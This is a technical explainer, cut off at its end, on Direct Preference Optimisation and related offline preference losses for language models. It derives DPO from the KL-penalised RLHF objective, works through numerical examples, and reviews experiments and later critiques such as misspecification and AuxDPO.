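# Direct Preference Optimisation and Related Offline Preference Losses for Language Models

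## Preference data, reference models and the objective with a KL penalty

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train ChatGPT. Two related methods are IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation). All three train the model directly on a fixed set of judgements, without using a second model to score responses or generating new text during training.

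The older procedure optimises an objective that trades reward against distance from a starting model. DPO follows algebraically from that objective, so it helps to understand the objective first.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

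log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 (all logarithms here are natural). A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ and a log-probability of −44.6. A good response can therefore have a very low probability just because it is long, which is one reason to track how a response's log-probability changes in training instead of its raw value.

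Scoring an existing response is also much faster than generating a new one. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the response's tokens, whereas generation needs a step for each token.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

A model pretrained only on web text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which such a model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and then Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts x paired with good responses y, adjusting its parameters to lower the average of −log π(y|x). The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally skips the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

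Every example in supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of some response, and none marks a response as one to avoid or as the worse of two passable ones. Xiao and Zhu (2025) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that tone, style and subjective quality are also hard to convey through example answers. The practical case for preference data is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

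The fine-tuned model usually serves two purposes in what follows. One copy becomes the policy and goes on learning. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, written π_ref. The log-ratio measures how far the two have parted on a given response:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

When the policy and the reference model start from the same weights, the log-ratio begins at zero for every response. A value of 0.69 means the policy is about twice as likely as the reference model to produce that response, and −0.69 means it is about half as likely.

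### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the classic set-up, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a person picks one. Annotators may use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but trainers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice, which discards the strength of the preference.

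Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a strong language model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while labels from models are consistent but biased. For instance, a model acting as judge may systematically favour text that resembles its own.

Some tasks don't need a judge to choose the preferred response. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a correct solution can serve as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Tests can sort computer programs in the same way. These labels are based on assessing each response separately, whereas a person's choice establishes only that one response was better than the other, and both may be wrong.

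To turn choices into something a loss function can use, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the two scores as follows:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are 2 and 1, the first response is preferred with probability σ(1), about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. DPO's derivation depends on the fact that adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

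The assumption restricts how preferences across different pairs can be related. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each difference in scores is about 1. The differences add, so the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability σ(2), or about 88%. Real judges may not fit this pattern. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. The model also can't represent a preference with a probability of exactly 100%, because that would require an infinite difference in scores.

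### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games from human comparisons in 2017, and OpenAI later applied the approach to language models. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to learn the preferences, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues divide this process into three phases, whereas *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) takes the fine-tuned model as given and counts two.

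The first of those two stages fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers typically build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the internal representation at the last token into a score. They then train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which means minimising

−E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

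where E denotes the average over the preference pairs. A reward model that scores both responses equally incurs a loss of 0.69 on that pair. If it puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss falls to 0.31; if it puts the rejected response ahead by 1, the loss rises to 1.31. Although this training uses pairs, the finished model scores one response at a time.

The second stage trains the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from the reference model:

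maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The prompts x come from a dataset, and the responses y come from the policy itself. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

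Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each of them 50%, and the policy has moved to 88% for A and 12% for B. The KL divergence is 0.88 × log(0.88/0.50) + 0.12 × log(0.12/0.50), or about 0.33. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.43, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although researchers often call it one.

Now let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The objective then takes these values:

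| Policy's split, A to B | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 62 to 38 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 88 to 12 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 100 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.39 |

Without the penalty, the best policy always answers A. With the penalty, it sometimes answers B, even though A has the higher reward. It answers B about 12% of the time with β = 0.5 and about 38% with β = 2, because a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began.

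The reward model was trained on responses that resemble the reference model's, and Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate. The penalty also preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The direction of the divergence helps keep the policy near the reference model, because the penalty is large when the policy puts substantial probability on text that is very unlikely under the reference model.

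Experimental evidence suggests that reward models become unreliable when a policy is trained against them for too long. Lambert describes a study in which Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's scores no longer raised the second's. By then, the policy was learning the quirks of the first model. In bad cases, such over-optimisation produces repeated text, sudden switches of language or nonsense.

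### Why the second stage is costly

The objective averages the reward over responses sampled from the policy. Sampling involves discrete choices, so ordinary gradient descent cannot backpropagate through it from the reward to the policy's parameters. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes token choices more probable when the result was better than expected and less probable when it was worse.

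Each round requires newly generated text, which is slow. The gradient estimates vary considerably from batch to batch because they use a limited sample of responses, and Xiao and Zhu say this variance contributes to unstable training. The standard arrangement they describe uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model supplies the "expectations" above by estimating the reward still to come from a partly written response. If all four models have seven billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes, and training requires more memory. Some newer algorithms replace the value model with a comparison of several responses to the same prompt, but they still have to generate those responses.

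For the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 Think model, which has 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took much longer than DPO. Lambert reports that a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 processors. The comparison is imperfect because these runs used automatically checkable rewards, not a reward model fitted to preferences. But both kinds of reinforcement learning use compute to generate long responses repeatedly.

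A more direct method was attractive because the pairs already record which response was preferred, and a single forward pass through the policy gives the log-probability of any response in them. A loss computed from these preferences and log-probabilities could require only the policy and the reference model, with no reward model, value model or sampling.

### Offline, online and self-generated data

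Training is offline when the dataset is fixed before training starts. It is online when the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model, a person or a set of tests labels them. The second stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback is online, even though the reward model learned from a fixed set of pairs.

In self-generated data, also called on-policy data, the responses come from the model about to be trained or from a recent version of it. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the current policy produced the data for the current update. In preference training, the term is looser and usually covers responses from the checkpoint just before that training begins.

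A dataset can therefore be both self-generated and offline. A developer might sample ten programs per problem from a model, test them, freeze the results and train the same model on them. The data match the policy at the first step, but less closely as the policy changes. In many public preference datasets, other models wrote the responses, so the data don't match the policy even at the start. When the model that generated a dataset's responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a substitute reference model on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the text that the policy will learn from.

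In their basic form, DPO, IPO and KTO are all offline and compare the policy with a frozen reference model. DPO takes a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one was preferred. IPO takes the same input but uses a different loss. KTO takes a prompt with a single response and a label of good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or a program's failed test.

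## Direct Preference Optimisation: derivation, gradient and first results

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the KL-penalised objective analytically. The solution is a formula for the best policy under any given reward function. Rearranging it gives the reward for which a given policy would be best, so the policy can be trained directly with the loss normally used for a reward model.

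### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt x, the aim is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the responses y come from the policy π, and the second term averages to the KL penalty. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref. The product π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) is positive, but over all responses it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing by its sum makes it a probability distribution:

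Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ) − log Z(x)

The sum Z(x), called the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on π. Changing π therefore changes only the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

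The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and 0.5, which give the 88% and 12% found there.

The formula alone doesn't produce a usable model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses.

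### From the formula to a loss

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the two-response example, the first term is 0.28 for the better response and −0.72 for the worse one. The second term is 0.72 for both, so the two terms add up to the original rewards of 1 and 0.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for each and cancels from the difference in the Bradley-Terry model:

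P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The intractable sum has disappeared. What remains is a prediction about human choices that depends only on the best policy and the reference model. Nobody has the best policy in hand, so the last step is to put the trainable policy π in its place and look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

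L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The expression inside σ is β times the margin. The loss is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with β times the log-ratio as the score, which is why Rafailov and colleagues call this score an implicit reward. They also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses, where the partition function cancels in the same way.

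### Which rewards a log-ratio can represent

Because π is a probability distribution, the implicit reward r must make π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) sum to 1 over all responses y for every prompt x. Ordinary rewards don't have this restriction. It might seem to rule out some of the rewards that people's preferences could reflect.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, since f(x) cancels in every comparison. They also have the same best policy, because the extra factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x). The theorem is that, if β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form

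r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

for some policy π. To find it, take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x). The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by the formula above it equals β log(π*/π_ref).

Each class contains only one such reward. If policies π and π′ both gave such a reward in the same class, then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for some function f(x) and every response y. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero and the policies are identical.

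On this basis, the paper says DPO works without "loss of generality". However, the theorem lets π be any distribution, and a neural network can't represent every distribution.

### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). Applying the chain rule to the DPO loss, with r̂ for the implicit reward, gives

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ]

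A step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) scales both changes, and is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. (The sign inside σ is correct here and in the paper's main text, but reversed in an appendix.)

When training starts from the reference model, every pair initially has a weight of 0.5. The weight rises to 0.88 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by a margin of 2, and falls to 0.12 for one that it ranks correctly by the same margin. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, so it affects the updates only through this weight.

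The weight seems to matter a great deal in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) without the weight. On Reddit summaries, the trained model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability can fall without limit, so making the rejected response less likely always reduces the unweighted loss. Under DPO, the weight shrinks the gradient as the margin grows.

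### Implementation and a worked example

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each of the two responses. Only the policy's need gradients. The reference model's never change, so a developer can compute them once before training and then remove that model from memory. In a few lines, the code published with the paper takes the policy's difference in log-probability between the two responses, subtracts the reference model's, multiplies by β, and applies −log σ.

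The default settings were β = 0.1, 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate that rose from zero to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. For summarisation, β was 0.5.

β was originally the strength of the KL penalty, but DPO never computes a KL divergence during training. In the DPO loss, β determines how large the margin between the log-ratios of y_w and y_l must be to predict a given preference probability. To predict that people choose y_w 73% of the time, β times the margin must equal 1, which requires a margin of 10 with β = 0.1 but only 2 with β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it did in the original objective.

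Here is a single pair with β = 0.1, where the reference model initially favours the rejected response:

| Response | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability after training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −39 | +1 |
| Rejected | −38 | −42 | −4 |

Before training, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. After training, the margin is 1 − (−4) = 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. The loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 and the weight to σ(−0.5) = 0.378.

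The loss has fallen by less than a third, yet the policy has changed a lot. The reference model made the rejected response about 7 times as likely as the preferred one, whereas the trained policy makes the preferred response about 20 times as likely as the rejected one. The pair still has three quarters of its initial weight. With this β, the weight doesn't drop to 0.05 until the margin reaches about 29.

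Policy log-probabilities of −41 and −44 would also give a margin of 5, with the same loss and weight. The preferred response would then be less likely than it was before training, which does happen in practice.

### The experiments of 2023

The first tests used three tasks and models of up to six billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2 Large had to write positive continuations of film review openings, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to label all six possible pairs in each set of four, giving 150,000 pairs.

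Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could directly measure both terms of the objective, the reward a policy earned and its KL divergence from the reference model. They made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, including four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, and evaluated each policy every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with versions of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model's.

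The second task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Training started from a fine-tuned GPT-J with six billion parameters and used preferences from people who had compared summaries by a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 then judged the new summaries against human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, PPO deteriorated much more than DPO, in some cases to the level of the original GPT-J. The team had barely tuned β, so DPO might have scored higher with more tuning.

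People also compared the two methods' summaries directly and chose DPO's 58% of the time, over 272 responses. If those responses were independent, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, so the result favours DPO but is not secure. GPT-4's preference in the same comparison depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, which would have put PPO ahead, and 54% of the time when also asked to consider conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it came closer to human judgements, and they found that the first favoured longer, more repetitive summaries. With the second prompt, GPT-4's choices matched people's 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time.

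To test transfer, the researchers gave both summarisation models news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons at temperature zero and 31% at 0.25, while PPO's won 26% and 23%. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts.

The third task, single-turn dialogue, is weaker evidence about PPO. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO's answers beat the dataset's preferred responses more often than not, and were about as good as the best of 128 samples picked by a reward model. For PPO, the researchers used a publicly available model, which never outperformed the base Pythia model at any prompt or temperature they tried. They therefore treated the best-of-128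 results as a rough stand-in for what PPO could achieve.

These experiments were good evidence that DPO, a much simpler method, could match PPO on small models. They couldn't show which method is better in general, and later comparisons with more carefully tuned PPO were less favourable to DPO. The paper left open whether its findings would hold for much larger models, and whether a slight late decline in the dialogue results was a form of over-optimisation.

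### What the shared optimum guarantees

Direct Preference Optimisation has the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that policy may still assign the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. The optimal policy balances reward against closeness to the reference model, which may strongly favour the rejected response.

In the worked example, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 2 higher than that of the preferred response. Suppose people choose the preferred response only 52% of the time. The difference in reward is then 0.08, which shifts the log-probability difference by 0.8 towards the preferred response when β is 0.1. The optimal policy still gives the rejected response a log-probability 1.2 higher. The preferred response becomes the more likely one only if people choose it more than 55% of the time, or more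 than 73% of the time if β is 0.5.

Substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model is valid for any reward and any reference model, because the formula for the reward always holds and the partition function always cancels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the substitution is valid only if the optimal policy makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one, and that otherwise DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives. But when choices follow Bradley-Terry, the less popular response sometimes wins, and those labels push the margin back down. The DPO loss therefore has its minimum at the same compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model as the RLHF objective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also produce a policy that favours the rejected response.

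They further argue that DPO can get stuck before the preferred response becomes the more likely one, because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. How much it has weakened by then depends on the initial gap. In the worked example, the weight is still 0.45 when the two responses become equally likely. It would fall to 0.05 only if the reference model had started with the wrong response ahead by about 29. Gaps that large are possible between long responses, so the concern has some merit there. They propose adding explicit constraints to the objective so that the preferred response must end up more likely.

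*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of what DPO optimises for. It shows that lowering the loss towards its theoretical minimum brings the policy closer to increasing the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's, relative to the reference model, on as many pairs as possible. This guarantee covers only the change in the ratio. The preferred response may still be less likely than the other, its own probability may not rise, and the text the model generates may not improve. The paper also examines preferences that no score can represent, where even a model with unlimited capacity would fall short.

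### When the policy can't represent the reward

The phrase "for some policy π" raises a more serious problem for the claim that DPO loses nothing. A language model has a fixed number of parameters, all of which affect its answers to every prompt. It can't set the probability of each possible response independently, so it may be unable to represent π* exactly.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Each policy the network can represent has an implicit reward, and DPO is misspecified when none of these implicit rewards matches the true one. Any reward, true or implicit, implies a probability that people will prefer the first response in a pair to the second. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects the implicit reward that minimises the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of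 the true reward, summed over all pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

If the true reward is in the set, the sum can reach zero and the weighting makes no difference. If it isn't, DPO can't eliminate every error, and the remaining errors tend to be on comparisons that are rare in the dataset, so the result depends on which comparisons were collected.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so no change in θ can raise both relative to C.

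Now suppose that almost all the data compare A with C. People prefer A to C 73% of the time, and with β = 1 DPO can match that figure by setting θ to 1. But this also pushes B down. The policy's implicit reward now predicts that people will choose A over B 88% of the time, when in fact they choose B 73% of the time. The dataset contains too few comparisons between A and B to correct this. Two-stage training, by contrast, first learns the three rewards separately and then looks for the best value of θ:

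| | True reward | Start | After DPO | After two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Probability of B | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| Probability of C | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely and left the policy worse than it was before training. More data of the same kind or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and exact minimisation. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and incurs no penalty.

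The reversal depends on the lopsided data. If all three comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the right direction and raises the probability of B to about 48%. We would also expect equal numbers if the pairs were sampled from this reference model, since it gives the three responses equal probability. The worst outcome in this example therefore requires data that don't match the reference model, and public preference datasets often don't.

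### A proposed repair

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, uses the fact that different rewards can lead a restricted policy to the same place. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B has no effect on the best direction for θ near the starting point, because θ only trades one against the other. The true rewards, shifted down by 1 to become 1, 2 and 0, can be split into two parts:

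(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can represent only the first part, which correctly favours B over A, and it doesn't need to represent the second. Ordinary DPO goes wrong because it uses θ, its only parameter, to fit A's advantage over C.

AuxDPO therefore adds an adjustable number δ for each response in the dataset. The argument of σ in the loss becomes

β · margin + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l)

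If the values δ(x, y) were unrestricted, they could fit the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty discourages this by keeping the average of δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) close to zero, so that δ, used as a reward, would not push the policy away from the reference model. For large models, the method applies the penalty approximately within each batch. It takes more compute than ordinary DPO because it requires gradients of the reference model's log-probabilities.

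The theoretical guarantee applies when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. In the three-response example with β = 1, AuxDPO sets θ to −0.5, while the best value is about −1. Its average reward is 2.20, well above DPO's 1.85 but below two-stage training's 2.42. The β of 0.1 common in practice may be far smaller than the proof requires, depending on the scale of the rewards.

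Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. The gap was smaller when the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, where DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. On another benchmark, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher probability, DPO left the smallest model about 8% worse than before training, whereas AuxDPO improved it by 18%.

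These gains are substantial, and AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when the researchers trained only a small part of the network, as one would expect if limited policies were the cause. The evidence is still indirect. The reported comparisons don't include two-stage training, so they can't show whether AuxDPO brought the policies closer to the result it is meant to recover. The extra numbers might also help in other ways, such as by absorbing mislabelled pairs.

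### Limited reward models

The three-response example gives two-stage training a perfect reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop that assumption. They describe Gopalan's paper as concurrent work, and their analysis is the closest thing to a reply. It compares the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation, according to whether each model can represent what it needs to:

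| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | Two-stage training at least as good | Either may win |

In both unequal cases, they construct examples where one method is strictly better. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model, so matching the data to that model may prevent the reversal described above but doesn't always close the gap between the methods. When only the policy is limited, sampling fresh pairs during training doesn't always close the gap either.

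When neither model is adequate but the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios, the two methods make the same errors in fitting the preferences and give the same result. This qualifies Gopalan's objection. A separate reward model helps when it can represent something the policy can't, but it can be the weaker of the two. OpenAI, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

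Shi and colleagues checked the pattern on GPT-2 Large with three random seeds, comparing two-stage training with a version of DPO that samples new pairs during training. Two-stage training did better when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, while DPO did better when most of the reward model's layers were frozen.

They also find a difference that remains when both models are adequate but data are scarce. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that might follow, so it must learn a combination of the reward and the reference model's behaviour. In a constructed two-token task where the reward depends on only k out of d features, the squared error of a suitable reward model shrinks roughly as k log d / n with n comparisons, while DPO's can't shrink faster than about d / n. With 10 relevant features out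 of 1,000, the second rate is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis that on tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one, a simple reward function may need fewer examples to learn than a good policy does.

Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat PPO in the original sentiment experiment, since that reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. This could account for PPO's results with learned rewards, but not for why DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the classifier's true scores. Exact optimisation of the objective with the true reward and the same network would have done at least as well as DPO, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum in those runs.

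## ΨPO and IPO: optimising preference probabilities directly

DPO and reward-based training both turn people's choices into scores by assuming the Bradley-Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed an objective that uses the preference probabilities directly. They called it ΨPO, or Ψ-preference optimisation, after an adjustable function Ψ. One choice of Ψ gives DPO, and another gives a new loss, IPO.

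### The general objective

Let p*(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. The formulas below all concern a single prompt, so they leave out x. The objective is

maximise over π: E[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y′) ) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The response y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, which also supplied the responses in the preference dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of a probability, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. The objective therefore rewards the policy for producing responses that are likely to be preferred to those from μ, and Ψ determines how much reward each preference probability earns.

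This objective has the same form as the one for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward for a response is now its average value against opponents from μ:

g(y) = E[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y′) ) ], with y′ drawn from μ

The earlier formula for the best policy applies with g in place of r, so π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

### The choice of Ψ that gives DPO

Take Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), known as the log-odds or logit. Under Bradley-Terry, p*(y ≻ y′) equals σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The logit is the inverse of σ, so Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) is simply r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over opponents gives

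g(y) = r(y) − E[ r(y′) ]

The second term is the same for every y, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), which is also the optimum of DPO and of reward-based training with the true reward.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, there is no true reward, but part of this equivalence still holds. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training share an optimum if the reward model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparisons. The proof relies on a policy's DPO loss being equal to the Bradley-Terry loss of its implicit reward. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the one from two-stage training, its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than the fitted reward model, which is impossible because the fitted model minimises that loss.

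Both methods can then differ from the logit version of ΨPO, which averages the actual log-odds instead of fitting scores to them. The result also requires a finite best-fitting reward, which may not exist when some preferences are certain.

### Why certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

Suppose there are only two responses and everyone prefers y₁ to y₂. The preference probability is then 1, and its log-odds are infinite. They remain infinite when divided by τ, so the best policy gives y₂ a probability of zero however strong the KL penalty is.

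The logit is already steep before that point. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to its log-odds, whereas raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Optimising log-odds therefore strongly rewards making near-certain wins even more certain.

Preferences can look certain in a dataset when they aren't. If 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and three people chosen at random judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose y₁. With only one judgement per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous. A policy that can fit each pair separately would then push the probability of every rejected response towards zero.

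A real network's parameters affect many prompts at once, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how far the margin can grow. Developers also usually stop training long before the loss reaches its limit. DPO therefore pushes the margin towards infinity when the labels are unanimous, but a given training run may end long before the margin becomes very large.

The same problem could affect two-stage training, since the reward model's best fit to unanimous labels also makes the difference in reward infinite. In practice, regularisation keeps the reward model's scores finite. Suppose it scores y₁ higher by 3, which implies a 95% preference. The second stage then aims for a margin of 3/β, which is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so the KL penalty works as intended. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that underfitting the reward model is an important safeguard, and that DPO loses this safeguard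 because it doesn't train a reward model.

In the two-response case, stopping DPO when β times the margin reached 3 would produce the same policy. The protection comes from not fitting the labels completely. A separate reward model makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Deriving IPO

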